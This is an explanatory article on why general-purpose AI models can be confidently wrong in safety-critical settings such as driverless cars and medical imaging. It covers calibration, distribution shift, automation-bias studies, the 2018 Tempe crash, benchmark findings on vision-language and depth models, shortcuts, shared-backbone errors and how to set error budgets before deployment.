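# Confidently wrong general-purpose AI models in safety-critical use, and how reliability estimates inform the decision to deploy

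## What general-purpose models are, and why confident errors do the most harm

A general-purpose AI model, or foundation model, is a large neural network that its developers train on broad data and other people adapt to their own tasks. Examples include the language models behind chatbots and image models built into driverless cars or software for reading medical scans. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) defines reliability as the capacity to perform the intended job accurately, consistently and robustly, especially under difficult conditions. In safety-critical use, where an error can injure or kill, someone has to judge a model's reliability before it is deployed, often without labelled data from the place where it will be used. Confident errors are the hardest to guard against because many safeguards respond only to signs of uncertainty.

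### From a pretrained model to a pedestrian detector

An engineering team that needs to detect whether a patch of a car's camera image shows a pedestrian can start from a pretrained image model. In pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage, developers train a network on millions of images using a task that needs no hand-made labels, such as filling in the hidden part of a picture or matching a picture to its caption. This produces a backbone, which turns any image into a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, called a representation or an embedding. No single number in the list stands for "pedestrian". Images with similar content get similar lists, so the useful information is mostly in where a list falls relative to others. The MIT News article *How to assess a general-purpose AI model's reliability before it's deployed* compares the space of representations to a sphere on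 which pictures of cats gather in one region and pictures of dogs in another.

The team then trains a head, a small part that turns the representation into an answer. It might use 20,000 patches from its own cars, each with a label from a human annotator. In the simplest case the head multiplies every number in the representation *z* by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

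*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*z* + *b*))

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and *p* is the estimated probability that the patch shows a pedestrian. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is near 1 for the labelled pedestrians and near 0 for everything else. The team can keep the backbone fixed or fine-tune it, which means letting this second round of training change the backbone too. A vision-language model joins an image backbone to a language model. It takes images and text and answers in text, and researchers have begun to test such models on driving scenes.

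Developers of a single-task model choose the task first, collect labelled examples of it and train the whole network to give that one kind of answer. They can then compare its answers with the correct ones. The makers of a general-purpose model cannot do this for every use because, as MIT News notes, they do not know all the tasks that users will later give it. Until someone adds a head, the model produces only a list of numbers, so there is no answer to check. Much of the checking therefore falls to whoever adapts the model, who did not choose the pretraining data and may know little about it.

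Products that share a backbone also share its flaws. Suppose the backbone gives nearly the same representation to a person pushing a bicycle at night and to a bicycle chained to a post. A head receives only the representation, so it gives nearly the same answer for both images, whatever weights the team chooses. Another company that puts its own head on the same backbone, for a delivery robot or a warehouse camera, inherits the same blind spot. Fine-tuning can repair it, but only if the data contain enough such cases for the model to learn to separate the two, and a team that does not know of the blind spot has no particular reason to collect them. Similarly, if a backbone used in a hospital loses a faint texture that marks an early tumour, every head that relies on the texture will miss it. Using two products to check each other therefore helps less than it seems to when both use the same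 backbone.

### Confidence, and what a change of setting does to it

A model's confidence is the probability that its answer is right, as reported by the model or computed by engineers from its outputs. For the pedestrian detector, it follows from *p*. If *p* is 0.97, the answer is "pedestrian" with 97% confidence, and if *p* is 0.03, the answer is "no pedestrian", also with 97% confidence. The detector can therefore miss a pedestrian with the same confidence as it detects one.

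The system around the model needs a rule for using the model's confidence, commonly a threshold such as 90%. Above the threshold, the car acts on the answer. Below it, a fallback takes over, such as a second sensor, a human or a safe stop. An answer is confidently wrong when it is wrong and its confidence is above the threshold, so the term depends on the system as well as the model. A miss at 93% confidence is confidently wrong in a car with a 90% threshold, but a car with a 95% threshold would have used the fallback for the same patch.

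Engineers choose the threshold using the data they have, but the car is then driven in other places. Source data are the labelled data from the setting where a team built or checked the model, and target data are the data from the setting where the model will be used. Distribution shift is any difference between the two that can change how often the model is right. For example, a team might collect its 20,000 patches on dry Californian afternoons and sell the car in a city with dark winters, where pedestrians wear long coats and carry umbrellas. Similarly, a hospital might buy a scanner from another manufacturer.

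A fall in accuracy would matter less if confidence fell with it, since the fallback would then take over more often. The formula for *p* does not guarantee this. The value of *p* depends only on *w*·*z* + *b*, which measures how far the representation lies from a dividing line and on which side, not how well the training data covered that part of the space. An unfamiliar image whose representation lands far out on the "no pedestrian" side gets a *p* close to 0, and so a confidence close to 100%, even if the training data held nothing like it. Language models can similarly state wrong "facts" with high confidence, which Yang and colleagues discuss as hallucination.

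### Two detectors with the same accuracy

An invented example shows how much a detector's confidence matters when it is wrong. The detectors in two cars each encounter 100,000 pedestrians and miss 1,000 of them. Both detect 99%, so a buyer comparing them on that figure would see no difference. Each car has a fallback that acts when the detector's confidence is low and, for simplicity, is assumed to work whenever it acts.

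The first detector's confidence falls below the threshold for 900 of the 1,000 pedestrians it misses. The fallback takes over in those cases, and the car fails to respond to the other 100. The second detector's confidence falls below the threshold for only 200 of its 1,000 misses, so its car fails to respond to 800. Although the two detectors are equally accurate, the first car fails to respond to one pedestrian in 1,000 and the second to one in 125.

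The arithmetic is a product of two numbers:

rate of unguarded misses = miss rate × share of misses above the threshold

The first detector confidently misses 1% × 10% = 0.1% of pedestrians, and the second 1% × 80% = 0.8%. Benchmarks that report accuracy give only the first factor, the miss rate. To match the first detector with the same share of confident misses, the second would have to cut its total misses from 1,000 to 125. A third detector that missed 3,000 pedestrians but was unsure about 90% of them would have 300 confident misses, still fewer than the second detector's 800.

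Lowering a model's confidence in every answer doesn't solve the problem, because the fallback has a downside each time it acts. A car with low confidence in everything it detects would brake for shadows, and drivers behind could run into it. The first detector has low confidence where it is likely to be wrong. Whether a given model does too depends on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence, and on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

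### When a human accepts the confident answer

Many designs use a human reviewer as the fallback. If the reviewer sees only the low-confidence cases, they won't see any of the second detector's 800 confident misses. Showing the reviewer every answer includes those misses, but each has a high confidence score beside it, so whether the reviewer catches them depends on how people respond to high scores.

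Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested how often 200 online participants accepted wrong answers from an overconfident AI. In each of 50 trials, a participant watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that verdict, and judged whether the verdict was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only usable clue. The AI was right half the time in every version of the experiment. Its confidence in a typical wrong answer was about 27% in the standard version and about 50% in the overconfident version, where the researchers had raised all the scores. During the first ten trials, participants accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, compared with 48% in the standard version. By the last ten trials, these figures had fallen to 19% and 18%.

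So people can quickly learn to discount an overconfident machine. But these participants learned the correct answer after every trial, and the AI was wrong in half of them. A reviewer watching a detector that is right 99 times in 100 rarely sees an error, and may never find out that it was one.

Feedback seems to determine whether people learn to distrust a chatbot that is consistently wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. Some of the chatbots always argued for the wrong answer. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to follow an always-wrong chatbot 21% of the time and an always-right one 67% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded people in 48% of cases, no less often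 than the always-right one, which persuaded them in 38%.

AI advice can also weaken a reviewer's own doubt, which is a safeguard too. For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose questions about small visual details in films because the AI available to participants nearly always got them wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In the first of five experiments, those without AI declined 36% of the time and those with access to it 6%. In a later experiment, average confidence rose from about 30 to about 76 when the AI was available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. A small payment for right answers and a penalty for wrong ones made people consult the AI somewhat less, but they were still less willing to decline than people without AI.

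These were members of the public on unfamiliar questions, but evidence from breast screening suggests that professional experience is not enough protection against AI errors. *Automation bias in action*, a conference abstract from a British research group, describes ten readers from the National Health Service's screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with AI software that marked suspicious regions. The software missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. In those cases, the readers' sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, according to figures from the published paper reported in Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. Eye-tracking also showed slightly fewer fixations per second when the software had missed the cancer.

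False alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. In the 14 cases where the software had marked something harmless, they correctly cleared more patients with its help than without it, 39% against 21%. The harm came when the software marked nothing, which a reader can easily take as confidence that nothing is there. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test set and used one vendor's product, and the readers had little practice with such tools, so the 39% figure can't be used to estimate results in a clinic. The study does show that a second opinion is not independent if the person giving it has already seen the first.

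### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with Uber's own automated driving system, which was built for driving and predates the general-purpose models now in use. The crash is still an unusually well documented historical example of misclassification in traffic, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a timeline accurate to tenths of a second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

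The car's sensors detected the woman, but the system never labelled her a pedestrian. Radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, with the car at about 44 miles per hour, and the system labelled her a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds it used data from the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to label her "other", meaning an unknown object. The label then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" before changing to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, "other" at 1.5 and "bicycle" again at 1.2. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

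The system used an object's label and past positions to predict its path, but it discarded the past positions each time the label changed. It then generally treated the object as stationary. If the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" held for a moment, the system assumed that the object was travelling along the neighbouring lane. Neither prediction placed her in front of the car. The predicted path did not cross the car's until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car could no longer stop in time without braking harder than Uber's settings allowed.

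Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before any emergency response, to avoid sudden manoeuvres over false alarms, and not to brake hard when braking could only make a collision less severe. The company had set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

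Earlier recognition would have left the car room to stop. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact, and braking from its speed at that moment within Uber's limits takes roughly 42 metres.

The label changed repeatedly, unlike the steady, confident error in the two-detector example. An engineer could have treated those changes as a sign of doubt and used them to slow the car. Instead, the system treated each new label as settled and discarded the tracking history that would have shown a person walking steadily across the road. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to catch the system's mistakes, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing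 factors. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as the car's settings allow even when it can no longer avoid a collision.

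## How pretrained models fail when moved to driving and other critical tasks

The system in the Tempe crash had weaknesses that Uber's engineers had designed into it. A team that adapts a general-purpose model also takes on weaknesses that come from the pretraining or fine-tuning data rather than from anyone's design. Researchers have found several of these in driving and medical models. An ordinary accuracy score can hide all of them, but fairly inexpensive tests can reveal them.

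### Answering without looking at the image

A vision-language model can often answer a question about a picture from the question alone, because its training text shows which answers usually go with which questions. When asked whether the car ahead is turning, a model can answer "going straight" because most cars are, and a reader can't tell from the answer that the model didn't use the image.

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested 12 vision-language models on DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions and answers about street scenes. They paired the questions with clean images, images with 15 kinds of damage such as fog or a failed camera, and completely black images. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, answered 59.0% of the multiple-choice perception questions correctly with the image and 59.5% without it. These questions asked what nearby objects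 were doing and had three options each, so random guessing would give about 33%. People who could see the images scored 93.3%.

The table shows the same comparison for all seven models that beat random guessing on clean images.

| Model | Correct with image | Correct with black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
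| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

A large drop in score without the image is better, because it means the answers depended on the image. With the image, Qwen2-VL 72B and GPT-4o score one point apart, so a buyer comparing only those scores could not tell which model was using the image.

Unbalanced answers had helped to hide the problem. DriveBench draws on an older dataset, DriveLM, in which about 79% of the questions about the car's own next movement had the answer "going straight". A model could score about 79% on these questions by always giving that answer, without using the images, and fine-tuning on such data teaches a model to do so. Xie and colleagues resampled the questions to balance the answers. On the balanced four-option questions about the car's behaviour, GPT-4o scored 25.5% with the image and 24.0% without it, close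 to the 25% expected from random guessing.

Balancing the answers didn't remove every clue. Many questions name the camera and give the object's position in the frame, so a model can guess how the object is moving. This may be why several models still did well on the perception questions when given a black image.

Newer models have the same weakness outside driving. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models questions about images without supplying the images or saying that they were missing. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the Claude 4.5 models described visual details, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time on average. On six standard benchmarks, four frontier models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without images, and the medical benchmarks were the easiest to answer this way. The researchers also fine-tuned a small text-only language model on the text of a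 chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outscored every frontier model and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose images that did not exist, it tended to diagnose disease, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. In a hospital, a model could therefore give a patient a diagnosis based on an image that failed to upload.

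A team can test for this by running its questions twice, once with the real images and once with blank ones. It should count how many individual answers change as well as comparing the totals, since two equal scores can come from different answers. The prompt should not mention the missing image. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell when the researchers told it that there was no image and asked it to guess, so a test that mentions the missing image will underestimate how well the model can answer without images. Xie and colleagues found something similar with damaged images, which models mostly acknowledged only when the question mentioned the damage. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, 2026) measured a related weakness, in which models answer even though the image shows too little to support an answer.

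### Driving tests of 2026 models

The models in DriveBench are now old, and newer ones do better on driving questions. *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 4,303 questions about video from six cameras around a car. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 80.1 out of 100, the highest of any model, while people scored 88.5. The gap was wider on questions about how the car and the objects around it were moving, where GPT-5.5 averaged 68.9 and people 86.7.

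Removing every camera except the front one, five of the six, made almost no difference to the best models. GPT-5.5 fell by 1.3 points and Gemini 3 Pro gained 0.1. But another AI model had picked the scenes because the front view was not enough, and several large open models lost 15 points or more, so the other cameras carried useful information. GPT-5.5 may be good at inferring the rest of the scene from the front view, or it may fall back on what usually happens in traffic. This test can't distinguish between the two, but the difference would matter a lot when a motorcycle is in the blind spot.

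Scores on planning questions, which ask what the car should do next, were a poor guide to perception. Five smaller models specialised for driving or physical tasks scored between 94 and 99 on planning, but only 28 to 34 on motion. "Slow down and keep your distance" is good advice in most scenes, so a model can answer well without detecting anything. A team that needs to know whether a model can perceive pedestrians should therefore not accept a planning score as evidence.

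In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let four frontier models drive a real Toyota Corolla on a 127-metre course of cones in a car park, with a safety driver ready to brake. Each model had up to three attempts, and only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt. Eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first turn, where the models misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on.

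These models did use the camera images, but still stated a wrong reading as fact. GPT-5.6 Sol treated cone colour as marking the lane edges. It described the car as "centered between the near green-left and red-right cones" in the same command that took the car over the line. Afterwards it correctly identified the mistake and wrote that it would ignore colour, then drove off the course at the same place. With one trial per model, the ranking could easily change, but the episode does show that neither a fluent reason for an action nor an accurate account of an error is good evidence that the next action will be right.

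### Missing a change in the weather, or the word "not"

A model can make some use of an image and still miss the detail that should change its answer. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) tested for this in six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Their benchmark has 26,788 yes-or-no question-answer pairs from the driver's point of view, such as whether to turn on the headlights. They tested the models in four ways: removing the image, adding simulated fog, rain or snow to clear scenes, rewording or negating the question, and asking about the positions of other road users at junctions.

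The table gives their results for the questions on weather.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy when "yes" is right | Accuracy when "no" is right | Answers changed by added weather | Accuracy on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1% | 76.0% | 46.5% | 13.4% | 36.6% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7% | 67.8% | 65.8% | 39.3% | 48.6% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7% | 43.8% | 85.8% | 28.1% | 43.2% |
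| LLaVA-OV 8B | 78.3% | 74.5% | 81.5% | 32.6% | 44.2% |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8% | 85.8% | 67.4% | 27.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 79.0% | 34.2% | 73.4% |

On average, the added weather changed 29.2% of the answers. Gangisetty and colleagues take this as a sign that the models respond too little to the scene, but they do not report how many answers should have changed. Fog should change the answer to a question about headlights, but not to one about whether there is a traffic light. So 29.2% is not an error rate, and some of the changes may have been from right to wrong. Moondream's result is easier to interpret. It changed few answers and got only 36.6% of the clear-day questions right, largely because it kept answering "yes" to precautions that clear weather does not call for. A team using this test should list in advance which answers the new weather ought to change, then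 count missed changes separately from unwarranted ones.

Negation was harder for the models than rewording. When the researchers rephrased a question without changing its meaning, the models were consistent 79–87% of the time. When they negated it, five of the six scored between 37% and 52%, where chance is 50%. One likely reason is that the captions used in pretraining describe what a picture contains and rarely what it lacks.

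A model that ignores the word "not" gives the same answer to a question and its negated version, so it gets the negated version right exactly when it gets the original wrong. Moondream answered 60% of the original questions correctly, so if it ignored "not" it would score about 40% on the negated ones, close to its actual score of 37%. LLaVA-OV would score about 22% but scored 44%, so the word must affect its answers some of the time. Qwen2.5-VL did much better than the others, scoring 73% on negated questions overall, but only 57% on those about junctions. Developers of driving systems that use written instructions or questions should therefore avoid negatives or test every one of them.

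The table also shows why a single accuracy figure is not enough. PaliGemma and SmolVLM are both 66.7% accurate. PaliGemma is about equally accurate on "yes" and "no" cases, but SmolVLM answers "no" far too often and gets more than half of the "yes" cases wrong. If "yes" means there is a hazard, SmolVLM is much more dangerous. Calculating accuracy separately for "yes" and "no" cases requires no new data.

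Gangisetty and colleagues tested only small open models, so their figures don't cover frontier models. Small models still matter for driving, because a model that runs on a car's own computer has to be small and fast. For this reason, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, limited their own tests to models of at most 10 billion parameters. They altered the images to simulate glare, fog, motion blur or a partly blocked lens. On questions about objects, counts and directions, glare cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1% to 29.5%. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about 50 to 63 percentage points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence stayed at a little over 90% while it lost about 30% of its correct answers, so glare would hardly have affected how often a fallback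 triggered by low confidence took over.

Glare did not reduce the same model's accuracy on questions from French driving theory tests. A model can answer many of these questions from knowledge of the rules. A team that tested only on them might conclude that glare does no harm.

### Shortcuts that hold only in the source data

In the weather study, all six models did better on night scenes than on clear days, even though clear days are easier to see in. Gangisetty and colleagues suggest that this is because the right answer to questions about headlights or lower speed is usually "yes" at night, so a model can predict it from darkness alone. Darkness is then a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the available data without being the reason for it. Training strengthens a model's reliance on any feature that helps predict the labels, whether that feature is a shortcut or a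 cause.

An invented example from pathology, where doctors diagnose disease from stained slices of tissue, shows how a shortcut leads to confident errors. The colours on a slide depend partly on the laboratory's dyes and scanner. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 slides with cancer and 1,000 without. Hospital A, which treats many cancer patients, supplied 900 of the cancer slides and 100 of the others, and hospital B supplied the rest. A head that used only the colours could label every slide from A "cancer" with 90% confidence, and it would be right for 90% of them. Hospital C, whose dyes resemble A's, then starts to use the software. Half of its slides show cancer, but the head labels every slide "cancer", still with 90% confidence, and is wrong for about half of them.

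Real pathology backbones do encode which hospital a slide came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten of them and found that their representations grouped slides more strongly by hospital than by tissue or cancer type. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which reviews this work, the hospital could be predicted from the representation with 93–99% accuracy for all but one of the backbones. The first paper also calculated a robustness index, which compares how strongly biology and hospital determine which slides end up close together. Only one backbone scored above 1, where biology has more influence than hospital, and it did so only slightly.

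The hospital's influence also affected the diagnoses. When heads built on these backbones misclassified a cancer, the researchers traced the errors to slides of other classes from the same hospital, which had similar representations. Removing the influence has proved difficult. In a later study of 20 backbones, which *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also reviews, accuracy still dropped between hospitals after researchers had both standardised the slides' colours and corrected the representations. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), another group fine-tuned ten backbones and measured the effect on slides from 34 medical centres.

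A team can look for a shortcut by training a small head to predict something that should be irrelevant, such as the hospital, the camera or the city. If this head succeeds, the shortcut is available in the representation, although the head for the real task may not be using it. The team can check by testing the task head on cases where the shortcut points to the wrong answer. In the invented example, these are the cancer slides from hospital B and the healthy ones from hospital A. They make up only 10% of the data, and the task head gets every one of them wrong. For a pedestrian detector, the corresponding cases might be people far from any crossing. The team can also leave one hospital or city out of the training data and test on it.

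### Image generators as perception backbones

Some engineers now build perception systems on image generators, which draw pictures from written descriptions. To draw a convincing street, a generator needs to capture a lot about how objects look, how big they are and which ones block others from view. In *Repurposing Diffusion-Based Image Generators for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023), researchers fine-tuned the generator Stable Diffusion to turn a photograph into a depth map, which gives the distance to the surface at each pixel. Their model, Marigold, matched or beat the best existing methods on several sets of real photographs, although it had never trained on real depth measurements.

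*Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long and colleagues, 2026) did the same for several tasks at once with Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator. The resulting model, Vision Banana, produces a picture for every request, such as one with all the pedestrians in yellow, and software converts the colours into data. Vision Banana scored 69.9 for overlap with the correct outlines on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, while SAM 3, a specialist in marking out objects, scored 65.2. Neither model had trained on Cityscapes. A specialist trained on that dataset scored 84.2.

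Vision Banana estimated depth more accurately than the specialist model UniK3D on average, but less accurately on nuScenes, a dataset of driving scenes. Averaged over six datasets, 88% of Vision Banana's pixel estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, compared with 82% of UniK3D's. On nuScenes, the figures were 64% and 84%. A car maker who looked only at the average would choose the model that did worse on nuScenes.

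The particular danger with image generators is that they may fill in structure that is not there. A small object nearby can look the same as a large one far away, so any model that estimates depth from a single photograph has to rely partly on what scenes usually look like. Generators were originally trained to produce plausible pictures, so where the image is ambiguous, their output can be crisp, detailed and wrong. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (Di, Wang and Xie, 2026) found that generators sometimes redraw a scene instead of converting it in place. The resulting map can look right while describing a slightly different scene from the one photographed.

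In *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) studied how depth models predict structure that does not exist. They collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements that create an illusion of depth on a flat or gently curved surface, and cropped each in four ways to imitate a limited or partly blocked view. In one driving scene, a depth model correctly treated a patterned stretch of road as flat when given the whole image, but predicted nonexistent obstacles when given only the patterned part. A car relying on that depth map might brake hard unnecessarily.

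All six depth models the researchers tried made errors of this kind. They included Marigold, which is built on an image generator, and models that are not, such as the widely used Depth Anything V2. Choosing another type of backbone therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

One way to test a depth model without measured distances is to compare its estimates for a full image and a crop, because the same patch of road should have the same shape in both. Another is to run the model on the same image several times. Many generators start from random noise and remove it step by step, and *Marigold V2* (2026) reports that depth models of this type are highly sensitive to the starting noise. Where repeated runs disagree, the image alone does not determine the model's depth estimate. Agreement is less informative, since the runs may all contain the same mistake.

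The way researchers score these models can hide two further weaknesses, one of which is error in scale. Di and colleagues followed common practice and stretched and shifted each depth map to fit the true distances as closely as possible before scoring it. Suppose a model puts a pedestrian at 20 metres and a wall at 40, when the real distances are 10 and 20. Halving every value gives a perfect score, but a car on the road has no true distances to correct its map with and would brake too late. This kind of error is realistic. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), which describes an open system similar to Vision Banana, reports that the system's depth maps had nearly the right shape but no reliable absolute scale. A driving team should therefore ask for errors in metres, measured without any fitting.

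The other weakness is that Gabeur and colleagues did not train Vision Banana to return an empty picture when the requested object is missing. In their test with many such requests, they first asked a separate vision-language model whether the object was there and used Vision Banana only if the answer was yes, so the published score measures the two models together. A team that used Vision Banana alone to mark pedestrians would need to test it on many images of roads without pedestrians. If the team used both models, it would need to know how often the first one misses a pedestrian, because Vision Banana would never process those images.

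### Errors shared through one backbone

Products built on the same backbone can share flaws, such as the hospital's influence on pathology slides. Researchers who study "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same model, call the idea that systems with a common component will tend to fail the same people the "component-sharing hypothesis". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal study of monoculture to Kleinberg and Raghavan in 2021 and cites a 2022 study by Bommasani and colleagues as evidence for the hypothesis.

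Shared errors matter most when one system is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss 1,000 of the same 100,000 pedestrians. If their misses are independent, the second detector misses 1% of the 1,000 that the first one missed, so the pair misses only 10. But if half of each detector's misses come from a blind spot in a backbone they share, the pair misses at least 500, even though each detector still misses 1,000 on its own.

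The team can test whether the two detectors fail independently by measuring the share of pedestrians in labelled images that both miss and comparing it with the product of their separate miss rates. The team will need many images, because independent detectors of this quality would both miss only one pedestrian in 10,000.

Buying the second system from another company may not be enough to prevent shared errors. Developers often train small models to imitate the outputs of large ones (distillation), and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that this can pass on the large model's flaws. Models can also become alike without distillation. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more alike than those of two weak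 models from the same company. The researchers leave open whether this holds in other fields, but it is a reason to measure how often a car's two systems make the same errors rather than assume that systems from different suppliers fail independently. A second sensor that works on a different physical principle, such as radar, should at least not share the camera's blind spots, provided that its data do not go through the same backbone.

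### Where pretraining makes models more robust

Broad pretraining often makes a model more robust when the setting changes, so these failures don't mean that a team would do better to train its own model from scratch. In the study of 20 pathology backbones, those with more training data tended to be less affected by which hospital the images came from (a correlation of 0.69), although none was fully robust. Image generators also have an advantage in unfamiliar settings. When Di and colleagues asked models to outline objects in manga drawings, Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 55 out of 100 for overlap with the correct outlines, while the best specialist model scored 18. Specialists were still more accurate on the kinds of images they were built for. Manga drawings are very different from dark, wet streets, so the result does not show which type of model would perform better in a car.

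Whether pretraining helps seems to depend on the kind of shift. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) distinguishes between two causes of failure. The model may have to extrapolate to conditions that the fine-tuning data did not cover, or the fine-tuning data may be biased, as in the example of the two hospitals. The paper's experiments suggest that pretraining can help with extrapolation but does not correct bias.

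The formula for the pedestrian detector shows why. Training nudges the weights after each labelled example:

new *w* = old *w* + *η*(*y* − *p*)*z*

Here *y* is 1 if the patch shows a pedestrian and 0 if it does not, *p* is the model's estimate, and *η* is a small constant that sets the step size. For this purpose, *z* can be any fixed list of features, and pretraining supplies the starting values of *w*. Suppose that one feature responds only to falling snow and is zero in every patch the team collected in California. The update to its weight is then always zero, so the weight keeps its starting value. That value is probably sensible if it came from pretraining on millions of images that included snow, but it is arbitrary if the model was trained from scratch.

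Training can make a detector depend on a biased feature, whatever weight pretraining gave it. For example, if nearly all the pedestrians in the Californian data are on crossings, the feature for painted stripes is active in most of the "pedestrian" patches and few of the others. Each round of training then increases the feature's weight, and the detector comes to depend on the stripes.

A pretrained backbone may cope with snow that the team never photographed and still miss a person crossing between parked cars. The researchers conclude that if pretraining handles much of the extrapolation, the team may need only a small set of labelled images, which is easier to balance than a large one. The team could spend its labelling budget on images of pedestrians away from crossings and of crossings with nobody on them, instead of on another 20,000 ordinary patches.

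## Setting the error budget and taking stock of the evidence available

Before a team decides which images to label or which tests to run, it needs to write down where the system will operate, which error would cause harm, and how often that error can be tolerated. Those choices determine how much evidence the team needs. For rare errors, this is often more than anyone can collect before deployment, so the team also needs to know what conclusions the evidence it does have can support.

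### Operating conditions and the harmful error

The operating conditions are the places, weather, speeds, users and inputs for which the team wants approval. Driverless taxis already work this way. They are Level 4 on the industry's scale of driving automation, which *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes as the vehicle doing all the driving without a human, but only in specified places or weather. For the pedestrian detector, the team might specify mapped city streets with speed limits up to 35 miles per hour, day and night, dry or in light rain, with a clean lens. The car should be able to check each condition itself. If it can't tell light rain from heavy rain, the team is in practice asking for approval in both. A hospital's list might name the scanner models, the type of examination and the patients' ages.

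"Missing a pedestrian" needs a precise definition before it can be counted. A useful one is that a person is in the car's path or about to enter it, and neither the detector nor the fallback responds while the car can still stop. This leaves out misses without consequence, which can happen when a detector overlooks someone on the far pavement or loses a person for a tenth of a second. Uber's system in Tempe would have passed a test of whether it detected an object, but it failed under this definition. Braking hard when nothing is in the way is also a harmful error and needs its own budget.

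No formula gives the highest tolerable rate of misses, but the record of human drivers is a common starting point. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, estimates that human drivers covering the same 271.3 million miles as its cars would have had 93 crashes that injured a pedestrian, or one in about 2.9 million miles. If a car meets one person per mile for whom it must slow down or stop, and one in three of the people it misses is hurt, then a budget of one miss per million encounters gives one injury per three million miles, close to the human rate. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day would average one miss every five days under this budget, so a company might well want a stricter one. The better of the two detectors in the earlier example left one pedestrian in 1,000 unguarded, which is 1,000 times the rate that even the one-in-a-million budget allows.

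### Counting encounters, not frames

Counting video frames overstates the size of a test, because frames from the same encounter are nearly identical. A camera that takes 30 frames per second and films a pedestrian for four seconds produces 120 frames, and a detector that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat in one frame will probably miss them in the next. At 120 frames per pedestrian, three million frames come from only 25,000 encounters.

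The miss rate per frame is also hard to interpret. A detector that loses each pedestrian for about one frame in 100, which hardly matters, has the same 1% miss rate as one that never detects 1% of pedestrians. For the same reason, a hospital should count patients, not the hundreds of slices in each patient's scan.

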